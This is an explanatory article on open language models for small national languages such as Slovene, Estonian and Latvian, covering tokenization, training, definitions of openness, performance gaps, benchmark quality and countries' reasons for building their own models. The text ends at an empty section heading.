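# Open language models for small national languages: why countries want them and what stands in the way

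## What is an open language model for a small national language?

A language model is a computer program that predicts which word or piece of a word probably comes next in a text. By repeating that step, it writes answers, translations and summaries. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models and run on their makers' servers. An open language model is one that other people can download and run on their own machines. Since 2022, universities, public institutes and companies in Europe have produced open models for languages such as Slovene, Latvian and Icelandic, often with public money. Most of these projects took an open model that a large foreign company had trained mainly on English and trained it further on text in the national language.

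### Which languages count

A small national language is an official language of a state, with few speakers and little digital text. Icelandic, with roughly 350,000 speakers, is near the bottom of the range, and Swedish, with around ten million, is at the upper end. Between them are Maltese (about half a million), Estonian (a little over one million), Latvian (about 1.5 million), Slovene (about 2.5 million) and Serbian (eight or nine million). These figures are approximate because sources count emigrants and second-language speakers differently.

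A small national language differs from a minority language in having a state, whose institutions work in the language and produce text in it. Basque has more than twice as many speakers as Icelandic but no state of its own. To gather text for the Slovene model GaMS3, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, 2026) could draw on Slovenia's laws, university theses and the digital archive of its national library. A minority language usually has fewer such sources, and its speakers must seek money from a government that works in another language. The distinction is not sharp. Irish, for example, is an official language of Ireland, but most people there use English in daily life.

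### One Slovene sentence, from text to answer

In *Generative Model for Less-Resourced Language with 1 billion parameters*, Vreš, Božič and colleagues (2024) tested GaMS-1B, an early Slovene model. One instruction in the tests was *Poenostavi naslednji stavek.* ("Simplify the following sentence.")

A model processes this sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, using a vocabulary built from sample text. The usual method of building it, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often, adding each joined pair to the vocabulary until it is full. If the sample is mostly English, the vocabulary will include whole English words but leave out most Slovene words. Such a tokenizer might split the sentence into ten tokens,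 *Po/en/ost/avi nas/led/nji sta/vek/.*, while one built from Slovene text might produce five, *Poenostav/i naslednji stavek/.*

Those cuts are only an illustration, but Vreš and colleagues measured a similar ratio on a collection of Slovene news. The tokenizer of OPT, an English model from Meta, split the collection into 1.4 billion tokens. Their own tokenizer, which they trained on Slovene, Croatian and English, needed 0.68 billion. It needed more tokens than OPT's for the English Wikipedia, 5.6 billion instead of 4.7 billion. A model can take in only so many tokens at once (2,048 for OPT), so halving the count doubles the amount of Slovene text that fits.

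The model then replaces each token with a row of numbers from a table. In GaMS-1B, the table has 80,000 rows, one for each entry in the vocabulary, and each row has 2,048 numbers, so the table holds about 164 million numbers. These numbers and those in the 24 layers of arithmetic that follow are the model's parameters, and training sets their values. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which is about 1 billion for GaMS-1B and 12 billion for GaMS3.

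Pretraining is the stage that sets most of what a model can do, and the most expensive one. The model receives *Poenostavi naslednji* and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text in fact continues with *stavek*, so the training program nudges the parameters to make *stavek* a little more probable. It does this over billions of tokens, and nobody has to label anything. The quantity that it pushes down is the average loss over a text of N tokens,

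L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The best-trained version of GaMS-1B reached a loss of 2.699 on text held back from training. That corresponds to a probability of about 7 per cent for the right token (as a geometric mean), out of 80,000 candidates. Loss figures allow no direct comparison between models with different tokenizers, since the models are then predicting different units.

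Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. When Vreš and colleagues asked GaMS-1B to simplify sentences, it sometimes repeated the instruction, *Poenostavi naslednji stavek* ("Simplify the following sentence"). Their prompts contained several worked examples, each with that instruction, so it was the most common sentence in the prompt and a likely continuation. Current base models have the same limitation. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the December 2026 announcement of a European model, warns that the model has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability" and should not be used as a chatbot without further training.

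Instruction tuning is that further training, and it uses example requests with good answers. The GaMS-1B experiments give a rough idea of its effects. The team tuned one version on about 7,000 questions and answers from a Slovene history institute. On a reading test where the model had to give the numbers of the correct answers, the share of replies in an unusable form fell from 90 to 2 per cent, but the usable replies were correct no more often than before. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, about half the replies remained unusable. Tuning on one kind of request mostly taught the model the form of one kind of answer, which is why later projects collect much broader sets of examples. Many developers add a last stage in which the model learns from people's preferences between answers. The GaMS3 team had no such data for Slovene and used extra chat examples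 instead.

### Open-weight and fully open

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, even if its makers disclose nothing about how they trained it. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code and documentation, under a licence that allows reuse. For a government or university, the difference matters mainly for the last two rows of this table.

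| What a country may want to do | Through a company's online service | With an open-weight model | With a fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on its own machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modify it | Only as the company permits | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Audit it | Test its answers | Test its answers and inspect its parameters | Also check the training text |
| Rebuild it | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power |

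A hospital or tax office that runs a model locally does not have to send its documents abroad, which is a large part of Vreš and colleagues' case for open Slovene models. But permission to download a model is not always enough to run it. Vreš and colleagues needed at least 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, or a whole server with eight high-end processors, to run Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta.

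Because Google's Gemma 3 is an open-weight model released without its training data, the same team could retrain it on Slovene text but could not find out how much Slovene Google had already used. For Prelude 9B, anybody can look up the training mix, which is 80 per cent English, mathematics and code and 20 per cent other languages. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), an article in the German trade press, describes such disclosure as useful to companies that must check the origin and legal status of the data behind their AI systems. With published data and code, a country could also remove a disputed source and train the model again. This was not yet possible for Prelude at release, because OpenEuroLLM was still preparing the data from the final training phase.

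People use "open source" for both kinds of model. Vreš and colleagues apply it to Gemma and Llama, whose training data is not public. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) marks a model as "open" in its survey if the weights can be downloaded. Meta's chief executive announced Llama 2 as open source in 2023. However, the British industry body OpenUK notes in a July 2026 report that the model's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission and bars anyone from using its output to improve other language models.

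Attempts to settle the word have not succeeded so far. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition for software, requires the code and parameters but only detailed information about the training data. Its reasoning is that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the data. GaMS3 bears that out, but the argument covers modification and leaves auditing and rebuilding aside. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four labels instead:

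- *weights available*: downloadable, under a licence that restricts use;
- *open weights*: downloadable, under an open source licence;
- *open source AI*: also includes the training code, and the training data unless sharing it is legally or technically impossible;
- *open source AI with open data*: includes all of the training data as well.

"Open-weight" in its ordinary sense covers two of the ministers' labels, *weights available* and *open weights*. A fully open model falls under a third, *open source AI with open data*. The ministers say the meaning of these terms is contested, and their labels are not binding.

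### Three ways to get a model

A team that pretrains from scratch starts with random parameters and chooses everything itself, from the tokenizer to the share of each language in the training data. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, and the research institute RISE did this with GPT-SW3, a family of models trained on Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic, English and program code. No large collection of Nordic text was ready for use, so Ekgren and colleagues compiled one. They also chose a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, larger than most at the time, to serve languages like Icelandic better, though Icelandic made up only 2.7 per cent of the training mix. Training from scratch is harder for a single small language because less text is available. Vreš and colleagues count about 40 billion tokens of available Slovene text, against the 30 trillion that Meta used for Llama 4, and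 call training from scratch unfeasible. This is true for models of competitive size, but 40 billion tokens would suit a model of 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, under the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter that the GaMS-1B team cited.

Adapting a foreign base model avoids most of this. The team downloads the parameters and resumes pretraining, largely on text in its own language, a step known as continual pretraining. It usually keeps some English in the mix so that the model does not lose its earlier abilities, and it finishes with instruction tuning. Researchers at the University of Ljubljana built GaMS3 this way from Gemma 3. A team may also replace the tokenizer, but then every new token needs a starting row of numbers. For GaMS-1B, the researchers computed many of these rows as weighted averages of the rows for similar tokens in the English model,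 which worked better than random starting values.

The remaining option is to rely on a shared multilingual model. *EuroLLM-22B (2026)* describes one trained from scratch on all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. Another is TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, which emphasizes Nordic and Eastern European languages. A country that relies on a shared model does not have to pay for a whole pretraining run, but it has to accept whatever share of the training text its language receives. It can also adapt the shared model, which is how OpenEuroLLM intends Prelude to be used.

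### From GPT-SW3 to Prelude

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020 but did not release its weights, and most developers of large models also withheld theirs over the next year. Two publicly funded projects of 2022 produced open models. AI Sweden built GPT-SW3 that year and released it as an open model in 2023, according to Sahlgren's timeline in *Large Language Models (in Sweden, the Nordics and Europe)*. The other model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages. Several hundred volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face and funded by the French government, trained it on a French public supercomputer. In 2024, Vreš and colleagues judged that BLOOM and similar multilingual models either left Slovene out or contained too little of it to work well.

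Strong open-weight models changed the plans of small countries. Meta offered the first Llama to researchers early in 2023, and somebody leaked it within a week. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that most companies could accept, and Google and the French company Mistral soon released downloadable models of their own. Since then, work on Slovene models has mostly meant adapting existing ones. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data (2025)* cites the high cost of training from scratch as the reason. The Ljubljana group moved from OPT to Gemma 2 and then to Gemma 3 as better starting points appeared. Another Slovene model, Zlatorog, builds on Mistral NeMo.

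Meanwhile, publicly funded pretraining continued in Europe. By the end of 2024 it had produced models including Poro, for Finnish and English, and Salamandra, a Spanish-led model for many European languages. OpenEuroLLM, a joint project co-funded by the European Union, began work early in 2025 with 20 research institutions and companies, according to AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026). Sahlgren puts its budget at 20 million euros for 2025 to 2027. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a fully open model. In December the European Union's supercomputing programme granted OpenEuroLLM time on four of its machines, the first such grant to an AI project, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). The consortium released its first model, Prelude 9B, in the first days of December 2026. Its parameters are new, but its design closely follows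 Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

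## How much worse do language models work in small languages, and why?

On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest commercial models now do almost as well in most languages tested as in English. Models small enough for a hospital or ministry to run on its own server do much worse, especially at writing. They make mistakes in the language and lack local knowledge, and some reason less well than in English. These failures have partly different causes, but an average score combines them.

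### The gap in late 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, gives recent results for the Claude models on Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU multiple-choice test on 57 academic and professional subjects. Each result is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The gap with English is wider for smaller models, especially in the languages with the least text. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the table, reaches 99.5 per cent in German, 99.2 in Swahili and 98.5 in Yoruba, its lowest result in 14 languages. The much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 97.4 per cent in German, 94.0 in Swahili and 87.0 in Yoruba.

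None of the 14 languages in the test is a small national language. Yoruba has many more speakers than Estonian but probably much less digital text, so models would likely do better in Estonian. The test also doesn't involve any writing, since the model only has to choose an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that "output quality varies by language". Anthropic says it first reported the gap between English and languages with little text in its system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

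Estonian has a more detailed test. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, built seven tests from Estonian sources, without machine translation, and ran 26 chat models on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests:

- *exams*: 1,614 multiple-choice questions from state school exams;
- *trivia*: 800 multiple-choice questions from a board game, most of them about Estonia;
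- *declension*: 1,400 requests to put an adjective and a noun into a given grammatical case;
- *words*: 1,000 definitions for which the model must supply the word.

| Model | Exams | Trivia | Declension | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 90 | 89 | 96 | 63 |
| GPT-5 (commercial) | 88 | 76 | 93 | 53 |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight, 1,000 billion parameters) | 88 | 60 | 88 | 44 |
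| Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | 76 | 46 | 40 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 54 | 39 | 10 | 13 |

The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Lillepalu and Alumäe ran the commercial reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting, so today's best models probably score higher. The best commercial models already had little room left to improve on declension. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, roughly equalled the commercial Claude Sonnet 4 on average across the tests. But even with each parameter compressed to four bits, it would take up about 500 gigabytes, which is too large for a small office.

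A newer model can do worse than its predecessor in a small language. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 82 per cent on trivia and 94 per cent on declension, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64 and 82 per cent.

### Wrong endings and invented words

Estonian has 14 cases, and an adjective changes along with its noun. *Kollane päevalill* ("yellow sunflower") becomes *kollase päevalille* in the genitive. Gemma 3 27B got most such phrases wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B nine out of ten. Some of Llama's failures may come from misunderstanding the task, since its base version got 27 per cent right when the prompt included five worked examples.

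A declension test checks one form at a time. In *Localizing AI*, Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2025) tested how often models make mistakes in ordinary prose. They asked several models ten open questions in Lithuanian and Latvian, such as when the Soviet Union collapsed and which new countries appeared. Native speakers with linguistic training then marked words with wrong grammar or endings, words that do not exist, and words in broken sentence structures. They also checked whether the answers were true.

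| Model | Errors per 100 words, Lithuanian | Errors per 100 words, Latvian | Correct answers out of 10 (Lithuanian / Latvian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4 | 2.5 | 9 / 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.1 | 6.0 | 9 / 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.7 | 11.3 | 9 / 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 18.5 | 2 / 3 |
| Lt-Llama 2 13B (trained further on Lithuanian) | 1.0 | not tested | 4 / – |

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) later summarized this in *TildeOpen LLM* as an error in about one word in six for Llama 3, which is the average of the two rates for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model made an error in about one word in 13 in Lithuanian and one in nine in Latvian. About four in every 100 words the smaller model wrote did not exist in the language.

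The Latvian rate for the smaller Llama is rough because it is based on only 362 words. The team also ran the models in compressed form, with four bits per parameter instead of 16, which can cause errors. On a separate reading test, compression lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 6 to 12 percentage points in Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, but by only 1 point in English. Gemma 2 27B lost almost no accuracy. Some of Llama's errors may therefore come from compression, though an organization with modest hardware would probably run the model in compressed form too.

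Small models also understand these languages better than they write them. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues scored translations with COMET, a program trained to predict human ratings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78 when translating from Latvian into English but only 0.58 in the other direction. The larger Gemma 2 27B scored 0.88 in both directions. A ministry can therefore use a weaker model to summarize incoming letters than to draft the replies.

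The remaining faults in the best commercial models can be stylistic. Estonian has several words for "but". The most common, *aga*, appears about two and a half times as often as *kuid* in a large collection of texts. The language columnist Lydia Risberg removed the conjunction from ten sentences and asked three current chat applications to fill the gap, repeating the request three times. According to Daily Baltic's *AI models overwhelmingly choose Estonia's “kuid” for “but”* (2026), *kuid* was the first choice in 75 per cent of ChatGPT's responses, 84 per cent of Claude's and all of Gemini's. The sentences may all be grammatical, but a text that always uses the less common word sounds unnatural, and a grammar test would miss this. Ten sentences are too few to show how common such faults are.

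### Missing local knowledge

One trivia question in the Estonian benchmark asks where Nargen Opera usually performs and offers four islands as answers. That information rarely appears in English text. Gemma 3 27B scored 14 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on school exams but 43 points below it on trivia. Its trivia score of 46 per cent was not very far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

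A model can write a language grammatically and still get facts wrong. Lt-Llama 2 wrote the cleanest Lithuanian in the study by Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues, with no invented words, yet six of its ten answers were wrong. The Estonian results are similar. EstLLM, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the University of Tartu trained further on Estonian, got 81 per cent of declensions right, against 10 per cent for Meta's own chat version. It scored 20 points higher than Meta's version on trivia, but only 3 points higher on exams. Training on more text in the language evidently improves grammar much more readily than general knowledge, which depends more on the size of the model.

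Readers may not notice when fluent text is false. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 186 people to compare dictionary definitions with ones from GPT-5, without telling them which were which. The institute had chosen GPT-5 because it was best at imitating the dictionary's style, and participants generally preferred its definitions. But GPT-5 defined the rare word *sabajas*, which means "resembling a tail", as a person who constantly follows others around. Daily Baltic's *Users favored GPT-5 definitions in direct comparisons* (2026) reports that nine participants judged the two definitions of this word equivalent and seven preferred the invented one.

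*Eesti kultuur globaalpläusti ajastul* (2026), an essay in the Estonian cultural publication Müürileht, describes a library visitor who wanted a book he had heard of from ChatGPT. The librarian could not find it in any Estonian or foreign catalogue. The story is hearsay, and chatbots invent English books too, but readers of a small literature have fewer other sources to check against.

### Weaker reasoning

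Mathematics problems can test reasoning in different languages because their answers do not depend on the country. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) tested four open-weight models on school problems that translators had put from English into ten other languages. Gemma 3 27B solved 96 per cent in English, 92 in Spanish, 86 in Russian, 84 in Swahili and 76 in Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79 per cent in English and between 53 and 74 per cent in the other languages.

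These results do not include a small national language, and the scores do not simply rise with the amount of training text, since Gemma did better in Swahili than in Japanese. Differences in the translated problems may explain some of the variation. A model can also partly overcome the difficulty by working through a problem in English before answering in another language, which improved scores in earlier research cited by Takase and Honda. Reasoning is therefore the least serious of the three failures for a small language, at least when the model understands the question.

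### Why less text means worse results

In pretraining, a model directly learns only the word forms that occur in its text. An English noun has a singular and a plural, while an Estonian noun has 14 cases in both the singular and the plural, so many forms of a less common word will be rare even in a large collection of text. The model must infer missing forms from similar words, which it can do reliably only after seeing enough of them.

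Developers rarely publish how much text in each language they used for training. Takase and Honda estimated it by having models generate 100,000 texts each without a prompt and identifying the language of every text. They assumed that an unprompted model produces languages in roughly the proportions it was trained on. For Llama 2, whose language mix Meta did publish, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the true one (a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). By this method, English made up a far larger share of the training text of popular open-weight models than of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where it is about 40 per cent. English made up about 90 per cent of Llama 2's training text.

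European projects reduce the imbalance but do not remove it. Bergmanis and colleagues calculate that about half of EuroLLM's training text is in English and another 27 per cent is in German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. All the other European languages together make up about 9 per cent.

Small languages do better than such shares suggest because a model uses the same parameters for every language. What it learns about chemistry from English text can help it answer a chemistry question in Latvian. This is called transfer, and it helps more with some things than with others. Takase and Honda compared the Japanese scores of many models with their training cost, measured as parameters multiplied by training tokens. The relationships were approximately

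general score ≈ a + b · log(total training cost)

cultural score ≈ c + d · log(training cost spent on Japanese text),

where a, b, c and d are constants fitted to the data. General scores, on translated mathematics and academic questions, improved with all training, most of it in English. Scores on Japanese culture improved only with training on Japanese. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the cost adds about the same number of points. The fit is loose, with each line explaining about 60 per cent of the variation between models, and Japanese is a large language. But the same split between general and local knowledge appears in the Estonian results.

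In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral further on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew, another larger language, mixed with English. The model's score on questions about Israel rose from 59 to 83 per cent, but its score on a Hebrew question-answering test fell by about one point from 78 per cent.

Transfer should be stronger between related languages, which share words and grammatical patterns. Slovene can benefit from Croatian and Serbian, and Icelandic from Norwegian and Danish. Latvian's only close relative with its own state is Lithuanian. How much this matters is uncertain. In tests by Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues, who included Czech for comparison, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74 per cent of reading questions correctly in Czech, 62 in Lithuanian, 58 in Latvian and 56 in Estonian. Since Czech grammar is also complex,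 they conclude that the amount of training text matters more than the complexity of the language. But Czech also has large relatives, Polish and Russian, so its higher score could come from more Czech text or from more Slavic text.

### What a bad tokenizer costs

To measure how much more finely a tokenizer cuts one language than another, researchers take the same sentences in both and count the tokens. If T is the number of tokens, the ratio for a language is

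r = T(language) / T(English).

Suppose a page takes 500 tokens in English and 1,000 in a small language, so that r = 2. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so at an assumed price of 5 dollars per million, reading 1,000 pages costs 2.50 dollars in English and 5 dollars in the small language. A model that can take in 100,000 tokens at once can read 200 pages in English but only 100 in the small language. Writing a page takes 1,000 steps instead of 500, because the model produces one token at a time. A ministry that runs the model on its own machines pays no charge per token, but it waits about twice as long for each page and uses about twice as much electricity.

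Training costs rise in the same way. A collection of 20 million pages would be 10 billion tokens at the English rate and 20 billion at the other, so each pass through the same text would take about twice the computing power. Token counts can therefore make a small language look better supplied than it is, unless the counts come from the same tokenizer.

A ratio of two is realistic for a tokenizer made for English, as OPT's doubled count for Slovene news suggests. Newer tokenizers with larger and more mixed vocabularies probably do better, but the problem remains. Shmidman and colleagues had to check how finely each candidate model's tokenizer split Hebrew before choosing which models to adapt. For TildeOpen, Tilde designed a tokenizer that gives 17 European languages roughly equal token counts for the same content.

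For a language in the Latin alphabet, the ratio r should stay below about five, because English averages roughly four characters per token and a tokenizer can hardly do worse than one token per character (or two for an accented letter). Daily Baltic's *AI uses up to 180 times more energy for some languages* (2026) reports on a study that found generating text in other languages took between 1.4 and 180 times as much energy as in English. Tokenization alone could explain a factor of 1.4, but for a European language it could not explain anything close to 180.

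It is harder to establish whether splitting words into more pieces also makes a model less accurate. A word such as *päevalille* is probably harder to learn if the tokenizer splits it at points unrelated to its stem and ending. But the languages with the worst tokenization mostly also have the least training text, so either problem could explain their low scores.

### Why the gap is hard to measure

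Many tests in small languages are machine translations of English ones, and the translations can be bad enough to ruin the test. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined 12 tests for Icelandic. They randomly sampled up to 250 examples from each test, and three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled every sampled example as valid, flawed, or severely flawed. They found no valid examples in the machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and less than 10 per cent of their MMLU sample was valid. WinoGrande, which was translated by humans, had no severely flawed examples.

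A test described as human-translated may not have been translated entirely by humans. The paper introducing Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, says that fluent experts translated it without machine translation. In the Icelandic version, Ingimundarson and colleagues found a question about countries where the correct answer, Turkey, appeared as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues used the same test for the Baltic states, and GPT-4o answered 95 per cent of the Latvian questions correctly. This suggests that the Latvian version is better, since such a high score would be unlikely if many questions were faulty.

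EuroEval, a public ranking of models in European languages, has code for the worst Icelandic tests but apparently leaves them out of its published ranking. It does include NQiI, a set of questions and answers made for another purpose. One NQiI item pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with an expected answer about Kim Jong Un.

Translation errors make the gap look larger than it is, because models lose points on questions that make no sense. American content makes it look smaller, because a model can use what it learned in English to answer a question about US history in Estonian. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite research that found that 28 per cent of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions involving geography, 85 per cent concerned North America or Europe. A model can therefore get a high score on Global-MMLU, such as those Anthropic publishes, and still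 have large gaps in its knowledge of a small country.

Testing models on exams originally written in a language, rather than translated into it, can change their ranking. Bergmanis and colleagues found that TildeOpen and two other European models all scored about 60 per cent on translated MMLU questions, within 1.4 points of each other. On national school exams in their original languages, TildeOpen scored 67 per cent and the other two about 63. Bergmanis and colleagues suggest that the other two are too closely fitted to American topics or struggle with the harder language of original questions. Google's Gemma 2 27B beat all three on both tests, so a model does not need a European focus to do well on European exams.

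Small samples add more uncertainty. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

±2 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50 per cent on 800 trivia questions has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way. For the ten questions in the Lithuanian and Latvian study, the margin is about 30 points, and Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as pilot results. The sample of Icelandic MMLU had only 28 examples, but most of that test is unusable even allowing for a wide margin of error. Counts of language errors also depend on which mistakes are included. Gemma 2 27B made 6 errors per 100 Latvian words in the 2025 study, but almost 10 in a later one by Bergmanis and colleagues, who used the base model and also counted errors of punctuation and style.

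Another way to evaluate models is to ask users. Researchers in Estonia set up a website where anyone can compare two models' answers, and they aim to collect at least 50,000 comparisons, according to Narits in *Help choose the best Estonian-speaking AI*. Such comparisons show what people want from an assistant, which may not be correct Estonian. When Lillepalu and Alumäe ran a similar comparison, Gemma 2 27B won 64 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 55 per cent, although Gemma got only 41 per cent of declensions right and GPT-4o got 95 per cent. Still, exam scores predicted users' preferences quite well across the 12 models in that comparison (a correlation of 0.86).

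More local tests are becoming available. *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, 2026) announced a site that compares models on manually annotated texts in South Slavic languages and dialects. *Icelandic Math Eval* (Einarsson, Haraldsson and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of competition mathematics for Icelandic. In Estonia, the Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu* ranks models on six tests, which cover areas such as idioms, terminology and resistance to propaganda. The overall score is a plain average of the tests a model has taken, so a model that skipped a hard test can rank above a better model that took all six. The institute publishes the number of tests behind each score, so readers can exclude the incomplete ones.

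## Why do countries want their own open models?

Governments and researchers give five main reasons. They want to keep confidential data on domestic machines and avoid depending on a service that a foreign company or government can withdraw. They want models that are accurate about the country, and they want people to keep using the language as work moves to AI. They also want to keep people who know how to build models. Most of these aims don't require pretraining a model at home. Running any open-weight model on a domestic machine is enough for some, and better text in the training data for everyone's models is enough for others. A country needs to pretrain its own model only if it wants to decide what the model learns or keep the skill of pretraining.

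Officials often group these reasons under the term "AI sovereignty". *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, calls the term ambiguous and suggests "AI agency" instead, meaning a country's ability to act on its own interests. Few governments that use the term "AI sovereignty" expect to become self-sufficient.

### Confidential data

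An open-weight model can run without any contact with its maker, so a hospital can copy one to its own server and summarize patients' records without sending them anywhere. The privacy benefit is the same whether the model was made in Ljubljana or California.

Toms Bergmanis, a researcher at Tilde, told Tech.eu (*Most LLMs ignore Baltic and Eastern European languages*) that some clients want models on their own infrastructure, or at least within national borders, because of data regulations. Some of the Serbian researchers interviewed for *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026) go further and want public bodies to use only models that were also trained in the country. Domestic training isn't necessary for confidentiality, but it would help with the worry that a foreign maker has built in some harmful behaviour, which a public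 body could hardly rule out by testing the model's answers.

Still, keeping data at home does create a need for training in the national language. An office that cannot send its documents away needs a model that fits on its own machines, and smaller models handle small languages worst. Vreš and colleagues note, for instance, that the smaller versions of Mistral and Qwen do significantly worse in Slovene. Continual pretraining can improve such a model, so nobody has to train one from scratch. GaMS3, made this way, takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one high-end graphics card.

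### A service that others can switch off

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to put the company's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreign persons, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all customers (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The company called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). By 1 July it had restored access worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

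The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it made a hypothetical risk real. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held a workshop on AI sovereignty five days after the order. According to the workshop's memo, the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch", with much less concern about the models' dangerous capabilities.

A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the model's maker or the maker's government later decides, as long as it has a machine to run the model on and staff to look after it. Even a foreign model offers this protection. The London policy institute Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, though it adds that some dependence remains. A supplier can still stop publishing new versions.

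However, a model of 12 or 30 billion parameters cannot replace Fable 5. It might keep a ministry's translations and summaries going during an interruption, but work that needs the strongest models would stop. The Stanford memo distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the frontier, and notes that national plans often leave this distinction unresolved. For uses that need the frontier, a country needs some assurance of access. The memo predicts that the United States will offer such assurances most readily to countries that have something it wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Slovenia and Latvia have much less to bargain with, which strengthens their case for a domestic fallback, even one that can handle only less demanding work.

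### Knowledge of the country

A Serbian data scientist told Antonijević Ubois that "what isn't in the data won't be in the model." That is roughly true, but any developer, including a foreign company, can train on the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score on Estonian trivia suggests that a foreign model can know a small country well if the model is large enough and the text is available.

Estonia's government has offered Meta almost 4 billion words of text for training its models, and Meta is the second developer to receive access, according to ERR News' *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*. Utka (2026), who leads a large project to collect Lithuanian text, argues that Lithuania should help even the largest developers gather its data. Better tests can also help, because any developer can use them. The Institute of the Estonian Language is preparing 10,000 human evaluations to test whether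 open models understand Estonian language and culture, O-mag reports.

The weakness of this approach is that the company decides what to do with the text, and may filter most of it out or give it very little weight. Estonia has therefore also paid for its universities to train open models further on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. Kairit Sirts of the University of Tartu justified that project by saying that the Estonian in AI applications often sounds artificial, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*.

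Neither approach involves pretraining from scratch. Antonijević Ubois argues that models trained from scratch on one language consistently beat multilingual ones, but she cites a 2019 study, which predates GPT-3 and is weak evidence about current models. Training of any kind is a poor way to keep a model up to date with the law, because the model's knowledge ends with its training text. An office would do better to put the current statute in the prompt.

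Controlling what a model has learned is much harder than adding to it. Suppose Latvia wanted to be sure a model for schools had not learned the country's history from Soviet textbooks. Officials could train Google's Gemma further on Latvian history books, which would make it more likely to give the preferred account, but they could not check Google's training data for the old textbooks or be sure of removing their influence. With a fully open model, they could search the training data, but they would have to delete any Soviet textbooks they found and pretrain the model again.

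Joining a shared project gives a country only part of this control. EuroLLM's language mix is public, and Vreš and colleagues report that Slovene makes up 1 per cent of the 45 per cent of training data that is neither English nor code and mathematics, or less than half a per cent of the total. A Slovene ministry can see this figure but cannot change it. Even a model pretrained in its own country may carry foreign influence indirectly, because teams short of text often use other models to generate more. The Ljubljana team, for example, used Gemma 3 27B to rework a million Slovene web documents.

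### Keeping the language in use

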